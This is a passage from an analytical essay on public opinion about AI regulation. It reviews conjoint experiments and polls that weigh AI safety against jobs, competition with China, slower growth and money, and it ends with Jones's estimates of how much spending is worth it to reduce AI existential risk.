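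The wording may also favour safety. "People's safety against AI harms" implies that AI causes harms and that the rule would protect people from them, while "technological innovation in AI" mentions no benefit to people. Lundgren and Tallberg tried to correct for this by describing AI's benefits, such as higher productivity at work, as well as its risks before each set of choices. Still, a rule to cure diseases faster might have done better against safety than a rule to strengthen innovation.

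Respondents also never had the option of no regulation. Those who wanted AI left alone had to choose one of two regulations and could express their opposition only in the ratings. The choices therefore don't show how many people would prefer a safety rule to no rule, which is often the choice legislators face.

### Jobs, privacy and treaties

Other experiments show that people respond to particular harms and benefits, although none of these experiments tests catastrophe directly. Ehret (2022), in *Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology*, showed 932 people in Germany, the UK, India, Chile and China pairs of algorithms and asked which of the two they would prohibit. The algorithms varied in seven ways:

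- the risk of unemployment
- the creation of jobs
- privacy
- how easily people could understand the algorithm
- discrimination
- the field of use
- whether the algorithm made choices only between things or also between things and humans

At its worst, the unemployment risk applied to the respondent personally and to people like them.

Both the economic and the ethical features strongly affected which algorithm people prohibited, and their relative weight varied considerably between countries. The country differences are tentative because the samples averaged fewer than 200 people and consisted of online volunteers. Ehret collected the data in 2019, before most people had used a chatbot like ChatGPT.

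The design is still useful because it separates harms that tend to occur together. An algorithm that puts people out of work may also discriminate against them, so it is hard to tell from an ordinary survey which harm people object to. Ehret assigned the two independently. A researcher could do the same with catastrophe by telling respondents that some AI systems have a given chance of escaping human control, and separately varying the systems' effects on jobs and privacy. People's choices would show how much the risk of catastrophe matters to them apart from the other harms.

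People may also accept harms from AI when they get something in return. *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) reports on a survey conducted in 11 countries in spring 2024. Support for strict rules on AI at work was highest when AI destroyed jobs without bringing firms extra profit, and it fell sharply when AI also created jobs. People on the left wanted stricter rules than people on the right, but the job scenario affected views across the political spectrum.

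It is unclear whether demand for rules against catastrophe would fall in the same way. It might not, because nothing can make up for extinction the way new jobs can make up for lost ones. But people who think extinction is very unlikely might accept a small risk of it in exchange for large and certain benefits. Finding out would require a survey that states both the risk and the benefits.

The problems that worry people most can also differ from those they most want governments to act on. *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, by Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, reports a survey of 45,135 adults in the US, the UK, Germany, Japan, India and China from the summer of 2024. Respondents chose between proposed international agreements on AI that varied in how many of the world's 195 countries would take part (from 40 to 160), who would write the agreement, how countries would enforce it, and which problem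 it would address. People favoured broad participation, United Nations leadership and some form of enforcement.

When the same respondents ranked their top concerns about AI from a list of seven, they most often chose autonomous weapons and job displacement. But in the conjoint experiment, they supported agreements to protect people's data more than agreements on weapons or jobs. Gallego and colleagues don't know why, but suggest that people may think governance works better for privacy.

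That explanation is plausible. Someone may worry most about losing their job but doubt that an international agreement would save it. The explanation also fits the experiment in which a hopeful article raised support for regulation more than a fearful one did. If the same holds for catastrophe, many people could fear it greatly and still prefer policies on privacy because they seem more achievable.

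Existential risk was one of the seven concerns, but the closest proposed agreement was on AI risk in general. So Gallego and colleagues can't say whether people who rank existential risk highest would choose a treaty to prevent it.

The seven-country experiment and the survey by Gallego and colleagues also offered different options. In the seven-country experiment, Americans had no preference for international over national rules. In the survey by Gallego and colleagues, every proposal was international, so people could favour the United Nations over other leaders without preferring an international agreement to a national law.

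### Measuring how much an issue matters to a vote

A candidate-choice conjoint applies the same method to elections. People see pairs of hypothetical candidates whose party, policies, age and other features vary at random, and say which candidate in each pair they would vote for. Real elections don't allow such a clean comparison, because a candidate who wants strict AI rules probably differs from their opponent in many other ways.

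Coppock, Blyth and colleagues (2026), in *What Do We Learn From a Decade of Candidate Choice Conjoint Experiments?*, reanalysed 243 of these experiments from 52 countries. The 434,079 respondents had chosen between more than two million pairs of candidates. Policy positions and party mattered much more than race, gender, age or religion. In the American experiments, people typically preferred a candidate from the other party who shared their policy views to one from their own party who did not.

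The result does not establish that worried voters would cross party lines over AI, because it is an average across the policies that researchers chose to include, and an AI position may matter much less than most of them. A conjoint also shows each candidate's policies next to their party. In a real election, nearly everyone knows the candidates' parties, but far fewer people know their positions on AI.

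Alvarez and Morrier (2025), in *Do Polarized Issues Carry More Weight in Voter Decision-Making?*, developed a way to compare how much different issues matter to voters. Just after the 2022 congressional elections, they asked 2,109 registered American voters whether they supported or opposed 19 proposals on subjects such as abortion, health care and taxes, but not AI. Each voter then chose one candidate from each of six pairs, in which both candidates took positions for or against the same two proposals.

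The obvious approach would be to check whether candidates win more votes by supporting a proposal. But suppose half of voters want a federal right to abortion and half oppose it, and all of them vote on nothing else. A candidate who supports the right gains as many votes as they lose, so the average effect is zero even though the issue decides every vote. Alvarez and Morrier avoid this by recording whether each candidate agrees with the voter. They define an issue's importance as

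importance = P(vote for a candidate | agree on the issue) − P(vote for a candidate | disagree on the issue).

An issue that voters ignore has an importance of zero. On this measure, replacing the Electoral College with a national popular vote for president was the most important proposal, at 35.7 percentage points. A federal right to abortion scored 35.4 and single-payer health care 32.2. A lower top rate of income tax was the least important, at 14.1.

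These figures leave out voters who were neutral on a proposal. To include them, Alvarez and Morrier in effect multiply an issue's importance by the share of voters who take a side. This lowers the figure for the tax proposal from 14.1 to 7.4, which implies that about half of voters were neutral on it. The adjustment could matter a lot for AI. If a pause on AI development scored 25 points among people with a view, but 40% of voters had none, its importance across all voters would be 15 points.

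The figures are more useful for comparing issues than for predicting votes. People who see only two policies will give even a minor one some weight. Coppock and colleagues found that most features have smaller effects when people also see candidates' policies. A position on AI would probably matter less if people also saw the candidate's party and a dozen other policies.

Alvarez and Morrier also found that proposals mattered more when a voter's party strongly predicted their view, and that disagreement among voters was not enough by itself. If AI follows this pattern, AI safety may affect few votes because it has broad bipartisan support. The widening gap in fear of AI between liberals and conservatives could then make the issue more important in elections, while making it harder for the parties to agree on a law.

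However, the pattern comes from only 19 proposals, and causation could be reversed. People who care deeply about an issue may move to the party that shares their view, so an issue's importance could make it partisan.

### The missing experiment on AI and votes

No published candidate-choice conjoint appears to vary a candidate's position on AI. The closest evidence is *Voters Prefer Candidates Who Want to Regulate AI*, a poll the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute released while Joe Biden was president. About three-quarters of voters preferred a candidate who supported regulating AI to one who took a hands-off approach. But the candidates differed only on AI, so voters did not have to choose between the AI policy they wanted and a candidate who shared their party or their view on abortion. The poll therefore shows which position is more popular, but not how many votes it would win.

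A better experiment could build on the method of Alvarez and Morrier. Researchers would first ask voters how likely they think an AI catastrophe is and, separately, how worried they are about jobs, privacy and electricity prices. Ideally, they would ask a few weeks before the main survey, so that the questions don't make voters think more about AI when they choose a candidate. Voters would also say whether they support mandatory safety standards, a pause and a few policies unrelated to AI.

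In the main survey, each voter would choose one candidate from each pair, with randomly assigned parties, positions on one AI policy, and positions on another issue such as abortion or taxes. The most informative pairs would make voters choose between their preferred AI policy and something else they care about. For example, a Democrat who wants an AI pause might have to choose between a Republican who supports a pause and a Democrat who opposes it.

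Researchers could then calculate how much agreeing with a person on AI raises a candidate's chance of winning that person's vote, and compare this with the effect of agreeing on abortion or taxes. They could also check whether, among people equally worried about jobs and privacy, agreement on AI matters more to those who think a catastrophe is likely. It should matter more to them if their worry is a considered judgement, and about as little to them as to the others if the worry is shallow.

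The sample would need to be large enough to compare these groups. Alvarez and Morrier spread 12,654 pairs of candidates over 19 proposals, so each proposal appeared in only about 1,300 pairs. Showing an AI policy in every pair would give roughly ten times as much data on AI from the same number of voters. Several AI policies would be better than one, because the wording could affect the result. For this reason, Alvarez and Morrier included five climate proposals, whose importance ranged from 24.7 to 28.9 points.

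Half of the voters, chosen at random, could also see a cost attached to the AI policy, such as slower economic growth. This would combine the price test with the vote test. A policy that wins votes only when voters don't see its cost would be risky to campaign on, since opponents would surely mention it.

Even this experiment would probably overstate how much AI matters in real elections, because it would give AI as much space as abortion. Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026) ranked AI 30th out of 40 issues by importance to Americans in March, though AI was rising faster than any other issue. A large effect would show what could happen if candidates made AI a central issue and voters knew the candidates' positions. A small effect would be more conclusive, because a position that hardly affects votes when it is printed next to a candidate's name is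 unlikely to affect them more when voters have to look it up.

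## Falling behind China as the price

Opponents of strict AI rules in the US often argue that such rules would let China take the lead. Swartz notes that President Donald Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and David Sacks, the White House's former AI czar, have all made this argument. Losing the lead is a better test of what people would give up for strict rules than slower development is, because most Americans say they would mind it. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% of 2,000 Americans surveyed that spring rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10, and 37% gave it a 10. Gallup found that 79% thought it important for the US to have more advanced AI than other countries.

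When pollsters make Americans choose between AI safety and staying ahead of China, most choose safety. But the questions describe the loss vaguely, and many people doubt that the US has a lead to lose, so it is unclear how much Americans would give up for safety.

### The questions side by side

At least four pollsters have put this choice to American voters since the start of 2025. Change Research, where Swartz works, did so twice and names no outside sponsor. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports a poll that a Democratic and a Republican firm ran together for Fox News. Politico's *Poll* (2026) reports the outlet's own survey, with results on this question only for people who voted for Trump in 2024, split by whether they identify with his MAGA movement. Inquire, run by the Republican pollster Rob Schmidt, surveyed Iowa and Ohio, where Republicans were defending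 Senate seats. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio*, notes that Inquire did not name the poll's sponsor in its memo.

| Poll | Respondents | Safety option | Speed option | Result (safety to speed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change Research, March 2025 | 2,299 registered voters | Stricter rules, even if American companies become less competitive globally | No stricter rules | Majority for rules in every party |
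| Fox News, December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | Careful development, to manage potential risks to the US | Rapid development, to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
| Change Research, April 2026 | 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules, even if this potentially cedes the lead to China | No stricter rules | Majority for rules; more Republicans for than against |
| Politico, May 2026 | Trump voters who are not MAGA | Safe and well-regulated AI, even if China develops faster | Fastest possible development to beat China, even with fewer safeguards | 54% for safety |
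| Politico, May 2026 | MAGA Trump voters | Same | Same | 42% to 42% |
| Inquire, October 2026 | 501 likely voters in Iowa | Reasonable safety measures, even if the US is not always first | Innovation first, with fewer rules | 67% to 24%; Republicans 50% to 39% |
| Inquire, October 2026 | 504 likely voters in Ohio | Same | Same | 67% to 26%; Republicans 56% to 38% |

Swartz describes the Change Research results as majorities without giving percentages, so readers cannot tell whether 51% or 75% of voters chose stricter rules.

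Republicans are much more divided than voters as a whole. If about 200 of the Iowa respondents were Republicans, the margin of error on their 11-point preference for safety was about 13 points, so the preference could be due to chance. The 18-point preference in Ohio is less likely to be due to chance. These results and the tie among MAGA voters suggest that Republicans lean toward safety over staying ahead, but that a small change in wording or circumstances could reverse this.

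### How the wording affects the answer

None of these questions asked voters to accept a large and certain loss. Change Research asked them to accept "potentially" ceding the lead, which someone could agree to while thinking it wouldn't happen. Inquire's voters only had to accept that the US would not always be first, which would be true even if it fell behind for just one month a year. The Fox News question mentioned China only as a reason to go fast and included no downside to careful development, so a voter could choose care and assume that the US would stay ahead.

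Politico's question came closest to naming a definite loss, because China "develops faster" if the US puts safety first. Even then, the US could keep its lead for some time. The question also gave a drawback of speed, fewer safeguards, which makes it a fairer test than a question that mentions the drawbacks of only one side. It produced the closest result in the table, but the wording may not be the reason, since Politico reported only Trump voters' answers.

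None of the questions describes what would happen if China led, and voters have different ideas about that. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), which Morning Consult ran for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told 2,076 registered voters in February 2025 that China's latest AI models were on par with American ones. When asked which statement best represented their view, 47% chose the one about a threat to national security, 30% chose the one about harm to American businesses and jobs, and 23% said they were not concerned. So one voter who accepts "falling behind" may be thinking of a weaker military, and another of lower sales for technology companies. A question that named one of these losses would probably get a different answer.

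Some questions present safety as a way to protect the US from its rivals. In June 2024 the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that advocates a more cautious approach to AI, surveyed 1,040 Americans. TIME reported that 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" over moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. But the careful approach meant preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the US, so someone who cared only about beating China's military might well have chosen it.

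A second question in that poll had a similar problem. Half of voters wanted the US to use its advantage in the AI race to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, by enforcing safety restrictions and testing, while 23% wanted to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China. The first option assumed that the US was ahead and could restrain everyone else, so voters could choose it without accepting that the US would fall behind China. The institute's more recent *AI Toplines* (2026) also found a preference for safety review over helping companies stay ahead of foreign competitors, by 69% to 19%, but again the question did not present losing the US lead as a consequence of review.

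In 2024, three-quarters of Republicans chose safety when the poll defined it as keeping dangerous tools from adversaries. In 2026, when the polls defined it as not always being first, only 50% in Iowa and 56% in Ohio chose it. The polls also differ in date and sample, but we would expect a gap like this, of about 20 points, if many Republicans like safety rules that hinder foreign rivals and are less sure about rules that hinder the US.

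Two Fox News polls give a different impression. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reports that in May 2026, 80% of registered voters wanted AI regulation to put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation, and 19% wanted the reverse. That question did not mention China, but the result was almost identical to December's, when the question gave staying ahead of countries like China as the reason for going fast.

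Although the totals were similar, the pattern by age was different. When Fox News left China out, 88% of voters aged 65 and over chose protection, compared with 66% of those under 30. When it mentioned China, the older voters were less likely than the younger ones to choose care. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a June survey of 3,488 adults, 56% of those 65 and over called American leadership in AI extremely or very important, compared with 26% of those under 30. So the mention of China may have pushed some older voters toward speed. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two Fox News questions differed in other ways and each poll probably included about 150 voters under 30, which gives a margin of error of eight points for that group.

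### Adding the China argument

The best way to measure the effect of the China argument would be to ask everyone the same question about AI rules and include the argument for only a random half. None of the polls in the table did this, but older studies and comparisons between polls give a rough idea of what such an experiment might find.

The conservative polling group America's New Majority Project asked the same people twice whether they preferred policies that limited rapid AI development in the US or allowed it. At first, 66% preferred limits and 19% preferred rapid development, with almost no difference between the parties. After considering the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, 50% still preferred limits, while 33% wanted Americans to develop AI as quickly as possible. The poll is undated, but it is probably several years old because its write-up describes a 2022 White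 House document as a possible source of future AI laws.

This is the largest reported shift from the China argument, and it probably overstates the argument's effect. Respondents heard no rebuttal, which supporters of limits would offer in a real debate. The project also had no control group, and people may have guessed which way the researchers expected them to move. Even under conditions that favoured the argument, a clear majority of those who chose between limits and speed still preferred limits.

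An experiment in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, from a 2019 report, randomly assigned respondents to read either a short news article or no article. In the article, a national security official called for heavy investment in AI to stay ahead of China. Everyone then rated two statements. One supported more investment in military AI even if it made an arms race worse, and the other supported cooperation with China even if the US had to give up some of its advantages. The article had almost no effect on the ratings of either statement.

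The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Every participant in the GovAI experiment, including those who read no article, was first told that analysts believed an AI arms race between the US and China was beginning. The comparison group was already thinking about China, so the article could only add emphasis. The experiment shows that a second mention of the race has little effect, but a first mention might have more. The experiment was also specifically about military AI and took place before most people had used a chatbot.

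Two polls on international AI rules offer a third clue. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a February survey by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, asked whether the US should work with other nations on a treaty to regulate large-scale AI programs. Without being given arguments for or against, 77% were in favour and 22% were opposed. In June, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters about shared international safety standards after giving them arguments from both sides, including opponents' warning that adversaries like China would continue developing AI without restrictions. Support was 55%, with 26% opposed.

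Much of that 22-point gap comes from the answer options. In the institute's poll, 19% said they were not sure, while almost everyone in the Maryland survey gave an answer. Among people who took a side, support was 68% with the arguments and 78% without them, a gap of ten points. Differences between the samples could also explain part of this. Among independents who took a side, support was higher in the poll that included the China argument (79% compared with 64%).

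These comparisons suggest that the China argument reduces support for AI rules, perhaps by around ten points when the question is balanced and by more when it is one-sided. That would be too little to turn most Americans against the rules, but enough to determine which side most Republicans take, since they were nearly evenly split in several polls.

### Why separate ratings can't settle the matter

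Several polls ask people to rate safety and competition with China separately. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) is the most recent good example, because it surveyed a randomly recruited panel of 2,140 adults, between 24 and 28 September. Ortutay and Sanders reported that about eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. About half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. Republicans and Democrats largely agreed on human control, but Republicans were more likely to rate competition highly.

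As in the Quinnipiac poll, nobody had to choose between the two goals, and many people rated both highly. The ratings therefore do not show that Americans would give up the race with China to keep AI under control. If the exact figures were 80% for human control and 45% for competing with China, then between 25% and 45% of adults gave both goals a high rating. The choice would be hardest for these people, and their ratings do not show which goal they would give up.

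Like the conjoint experiments, even a clear ranking would not show how much people would give up. Someone who cares more about human control of AI than about falling behind China might still reject a rule that made AI slightly safer but put the US five years behind.

The same mistake can support the opposite conclusion. RAND concluded that Americans strongly share the White House's view of AI as a "must-win" area of competition because so many rated American leadership highly. But its question did not mention any downside of leading, such as weaker safety rules, so people who gave leadership a 10 might have given safety a 10 as well.

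Ratings also depend heavily on what else is on the list. In a July 2026 poll of 1,000 registered voters by the think tank Third Way and the polling firm GBAO, China overtaking the US as the world's dominant economic power came last among voters' concerns. The list also included online predators, scams and the cost of living (Whittaker 2026, *Proceed with Caution*). A voter can find those more troubling and still want the US to beat China. In the same poll, 76% agreed that the country needs national standards that protect against harm while maintaining American leadership in AI. Most voters apparently would rather have both protection and leadership than choose between them.

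### Whether people believe the cost is real

Someone who chooses safety over the lead might accept losing it to China, or might not believe that would happen. The difference matters politically because people who accept the loss will probably keep supporting the rules if China pulls ahead, while people who did not expect it may change their minds.

Many Americans doubt that the US is ahead in AI. In Pew Research Center's June survey, only 12% thought the US was more advanced in developing AI, while 36% thought China was, 18% thought the two were about equal and 33% were not sure. If Change Research's voters held similar views in April, most were deciding whether to risk a lead they did not think, or were not sure, the US had. Someone who thinks China is already winning would see no further loss in "potentially ceding the lead." But that person might instead want the US to catch up, which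 would make strict rules less attractive.

Beliefs about who leads in AI seem to depend on how pollsters ask. *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026) reports a survey of 15 countries by the research firm Public First, in which just over half of Americans still saw the US as the leader. Such a large difference between two polls from the same month suggests that many people have no firm view of who is ahead, and so no firm idea of what they would lose.

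No pollster appears to have asked whether safety rules would cause the US to fall behind, which is the most useful question. The 76% support for standards that protect people while maintaining American leadership suggests that many voters think the two are compatible. But agreement bias may have raised that figure, and voters who like a policy that promises both may doubt that it would work.

Voters may also want to keep America's lead by holding China back. In the March 2025 Change Research survey, majorities supported both maintaining the lead and slowing China's AI development. ARI found that 73% of voters agreed with restricting sales of advanced chips to China, and in the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, 64% supported export controls on AI software and hardware for adversary nations, with 16% opposed. Of the ten proposals that Inquire tested in Iowa and Ohio, keeping the most dangerous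 AI out of enemy hands was the most popular, with 94% support in Iowa and 93% in Ohio. Voters who support both strict rules at home and export controls can reasonably hope to have safety without losing the race. They might be wrong, but because they have that hope, their choice of safety is a poor measure of what they would sacrifice for it.

An agreement that also binds China would be another way to avoid falling behind. Yet in the America's New Majority Project poll, 74% did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with international limits on AI. Support for working with other countries is also weaker when the question offers acting alone as the alternative. In the May 2026 Fox News poll, 51% of voters favoured coordinating with other countries on AI, and 49% preferred that the US act independently. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, while six in ten Republicans preferred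 acting independently.

Some people take the disadvantage seriously and still want the rule. The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,202 adults about a treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons, which fire without a human decision. Respondents first read arguments on both sides. One opposing argument was that countries and terrorist groups that cheated or refused to sign would have an advantage over those that obeyed. 60% found this argument at least somewhat convincing, but 74% favoured the treaty at the end, so at least 34% found the argument convincing and still supported the ban.

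This is better evidence than any of the forced choices that people are willing to accept a loss, because respondents read the case against the treaty in detail. But that case also included claims that AI weapons would be more accurate and keep soldiers safer, so some people may have found those points convincing and dismissed the one about rivals. A ban on one type of weapon is also a smaller concession than falling behind in AI generally.

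Others reject the reasoning behind the race. Stephanie Stewart, a teacher in Utah whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, did not dispute that China was developing AI, but she objected to treating this as a reason for the US to do the same. She thought the country could be "more humane about it". A voter like her might keep supporting rules even if China took the lead, since her view doesn't depend on who she thinks would win.

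### Whether worried people hold out longer

If fear of an AI catastrophe is a considered judgement, people who have it should be more willing than others to risk falling behind China. None of these pollsters has published separate answers to a China question for people who do and don't expect a catastrophe. Change Research, Fox News and Inquire could each test this by adding one question about extinction or loss of control.

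In the December Fox News poll, about 80% of voters chose careful development, but only 63% were extremely or very worried about AI in general. Some voters therefore chose care without being very worried, just as many of Quinnipiac's respondents backed safety standards without fearing for human survival.

Party differences are a poor substitute for the missing comparison. Liberals are more worried than conservatives about AI ending humanity, and Democrats are more willing than Republicans to put safety ahead of competition. But Pew Research Center also found that fewer Democrats (34%) than Republicans (54%) considered American leadership in AI extremely or very important. Democrats may be more willing to give up the lead because they fear AI more, care less about leading, or dislike an argument they associate with Trump.

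Fear of catastrophe does not necessarily make people more willing to fall behind China. In the America's New Majority Project poll, 43% agreed that the Chinese Communist Party becoming the world leader in AI was a greater risk to American safety than rapid AI development in the US. Someone who expects AI to be extremely dangerous, and who trusts American companies more than the Chinese government, could want the US to win because of that danger. If forced to choose between safety rules and beating China, this person would choose beating China and look indifferent to catastrophe. To interpret the answer, a pollster would also have to ask which country's AI the respondent fears more.

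Another part of the GovAI experiment comes closest to a causal test. Two more groups each read an article warning that an arms race between the US and China could increase the risk of a catastrophic war. One article quoted Elon Musk, and the other quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people. The Musk article clearly reduced support for investing in military AI to keep up with China, so fear of a catastrophe can make people less eager to race. But the Hawking article had little effect despite its similar warning, and neither article clearly increased support for cooperating with China if it meant giving up some American advantages.

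## Slower progress, lower growth and money as the price

Strict AI rules could also affect people more directly than losing a lead over China would, by delaying medicines, lowering incomes or raising bills. Pollsters often ask about slower AI development, rarely about lower economic growth, and almost never about a sum of money.

### Slower development as a cost

*Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports on a 2025 Gallup survey of a nationally representative sample of US adults. In the survey, 80% said the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security, even if that meant developing AI more slowly. Only 9% wanted AI developed as quickly as possible even if that meant reducing the rules, and 11% were unsure. Support for the rules was 88% among Democrats and 79% among both Republicans and independents. Gallup's partner on the survey, the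 Special Competitive Studies Project, is a think tank focused on American competitiveness in technology, so it had no obvious reason to want this result.

The Republican figure is far above the share of Republicans who chose safety in Iowa and Ohio, where choosing safety meant accepting that the US would not always be first. The polls differ in date and wording, but many Republicans may mind the US losing a race more than they mind slower AI.

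Gallup's wording also made the rules easy to choose. The word "maintain" implies keeping existing rules, which people tend to be more comfortable with than new ones. The question combined AI safety with data security, so someone who worries only about identity theft had a reason to pick the same answer as someone who fears extinction. Gallup did not say which rules it meant, so respondents could imagine ones they liked.

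The bigger problem is again that many people want slower development anyway, so accepting it is a small sacrifice. In AP-NORC's September 2026 poll, Ortutay and Sanders report, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. Only the last group clearly wanted more speed, and it is about the same size as the 9% who chose speed in Gallup's survey and the 9% who opposed independent safety standards in Quinnipiac University Poll's survey. The Gallup and Quinnipiac questions may mostly identify the few people who want AI to move faster.

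Among people who chose the rules, 30% trusted AI at least somewhat to make fair and unbiased decisions, compared with 56% of those who chose speed. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), based on a survey of 3,152 adults in June, reports that optimism about AI's effects on the economy, productivity and jobs has since declined. Slower progress may therefore seem an even smaller sacrifice now, because people who expect little from AI think they lose little by waiting for it.

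### Breakthroughs, richer economies and monthly bills

A few poll questions mention something people might be sorry to lose. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports that 77% of Americans wanted companies to create AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs. The other 23% wanted companies to move quickly, even if that led to mistakes. But a breakthrough could be a cancer drug or a better chatbot, and someone thinking of the chatbot would not mind the delay. No poll seems to have asked Americans whether they would accept later cures in exchange for safer AI.

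Support was lower in a poll by an advocacy group that wants more regulation. Demand Progress's *Multiple Polls Show Americans Support Government AI Rules* (2025) reports that 57% of voters wanted more government oversight of AI companies, even if it meant slower progress. In the same poll, 79% wanted companies to prove their systems safe before releasing them. The mention of slower progress might explain the 22-point gap, but "more government oversight" probably also put off people who want safe products but distrust the government.

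Only one survey question seems to have named a richer economy as a benefit of faster AI development. In January 2024, the survey company Verasight told US adults that some people wanted to speed up AI development because it would improve lives and make economies richer, while others wanted to slow it down because of safety risks. Verasight's *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up* reports that 47% leaned toward slowing down, 24% leaned toward speeding up, and 29% took neither side.

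Among people who took a side, about 66% in Verasight's survey preferred slower development, compared with about 90% in Gallup's who preferred the rules. Verasight's mention of economic gains probably explains part of the difference, since most adults in AP-NORC's poll called growing the economy extremely or very important. But Verasight also asked about slowing AI down, which is a bigger step than keeping existing rules, and it asked more than a year earlier. Even Verasight didn't ask whether people would accept a lower income.

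No published survey appears to ask people how much they would pay, in taxes, fees or lost income, to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. The only AI question with dollar amounts is about accepting a local data centre. It comes from a Politico poll that Draeger (2026) describes in *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*. When Politico mentioned no cost, 37% of respondents supported a new data centre in their area and 28% opposed it. Support fell to 23% if the data centre would add $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12% if it would add $50.

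A charge of $5 a month lowered support for the data centre by 14 points, and raising it to $50 lowered support by only 11 more. People seem to have reacted more to being charged at all than to the amount. If safety rules follow the same pattern, even a small fee could remove much of their support. But people may resent paying for a technology company's electricity more than paying for their own safety, so support for safety rules may not fall as much.

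### What a 1% risk would be worth

Without a survey that asks for a price, economists can still estimate what price would make sense. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) does so using the value of about $10 million that US government agencies place on a life when they judge safety policies.

This isn't the sum for which someone would agree to die. It describes how people trade money against small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. For a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe, the same reasoning gives

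1% × $10,000,000 = $100,000 per person.

GDP per person in the US is about $85,000, so avoiding the risk would be worth more than a year's income. If the catastrophe might come at any time in the next two decades, people could pay $5,000 a year for 20 years. That is about 6% of GDP per person, which Jones rounds to 5%. By comparison, Jones notes that the US lost nearly 4% of GDP limiting the spread of Covid-19, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

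A 1% risk is low compared with AI researchers' estimates. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 of them whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. The 27% of voters who called extinction likely must also have had a far higher risk in mind. If "likely" means a 50% chance, multiplying by $10 million gives $5 million per person, which hardly anyone could pay. The multiplication only works for small risks, because people need some of their income to live on. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) models the choice of a benevolent planner and handles larger risks by capping the payment at what people have. The planner would give up 70% or more of each year's consumption to remove an immediate 10% risk of extinction.

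The $100,000 assumes that the money would remove the risk completely. To allow for spending that only partly works, Jones derives a formula for the share of GDP, s, that is worth spending:

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption, and $10 million is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. Jones first tries a very pessimistic effectiveness of 0.01. With a 1% risk, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 0.018, so spending about 1.8% of GDP would still be worthwhile.

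In the full model, Jones assumes that the danger comes after ten years and that spending can eliminate at most half of the risk. Spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of the risk, lowering it from 1% to 0.75%. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year until the danger comes. The table shows how this share changes with the assumptions. The last column converts each share into dollars, at $85,000 of GDP per person.

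| Assumption | Best yearly spending, share of GDP | Per person per month |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (1% risk) | 15.8% | $1,120 |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% | $1,640 |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | $590 |
| Risk is 0.1% | 0% | $0 |
| At most 20% of the risk can be eliminated | 5.9% | $420 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the avoidable risk | 7.2% | $510 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the avoidable risk | 12.5% | $890 |

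Doubling the risk less than doubles the spending, because people miss each further dollar of consumption more than the last. Spending also falls when it becomes very effective, because a smaller amount achieves most of the reduction in risk.

The best amount to spend can drop suddenly to zero. With the other baseline assumptions unchanged, this happens when the risk falls below roughly a quarter to a third of 1%, or when the risk is 1% but spending is only a fifth as effective as Jones assumes. When Jones ran the model 10 million times with randomly drawn assumptions, including risks between 0% and 2%, the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs. None of these figures give weight to future generations. Counting one future generation as large as the present one raises the baseline from 15.8% of GDP to 29.5%.

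Someone can take the risk seriously and still reasonably refuse to pay if they think the money would achieve little. A worried survey respondent who rejects a $20 monthly fee for AI safety may not be seriously worried, or may doubt that the government could make AI safer at any price. A pollster who names a price should therefore also ask whether people think the policy would work.

Jones calculates how much would be worth paying, which is probably far from what people would actually pay. In slides from August 2025, Jones says that $100 billion a year, or a third of 1% of GDP, is straightforward to justify. That comes to about $24 a month for each person, or nearly $100 a month for a family of four. Support for a local data centre fell by more than a third at a cost of $5 per household. If people responded to a safety fee in the same way, most would refuse to pay it, even though it is tiny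 compared with what a 1% risk of death would justify.

That refusal would be some evidence that the worry is shallow, but weaker than it looks, because people also underspend on risks they clearly believe in, such as heart disease. The payment is certain and immediate, while the benefit is uncertain and comes later. A better test would compare worried and unworried people at the same price. It would also vary the benefit, offering some respondents a cut in the risk from 2% to 1% and others a cut from 2% to 1.9%. If people would pay the same for both cuts, their answers reflect general concern about AI and are a poor measure of how much they value safety.

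### Growth against extinction

Money spent on safety is only one possible cost. A halt to AI development could also mean giving up much faster growth. In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones examined how large a risk would be worth taking for that growth. In his example, AI would raise consumption growth from 2% to 10% a year, but switching it on would carry a one-time chance of killing everyone.

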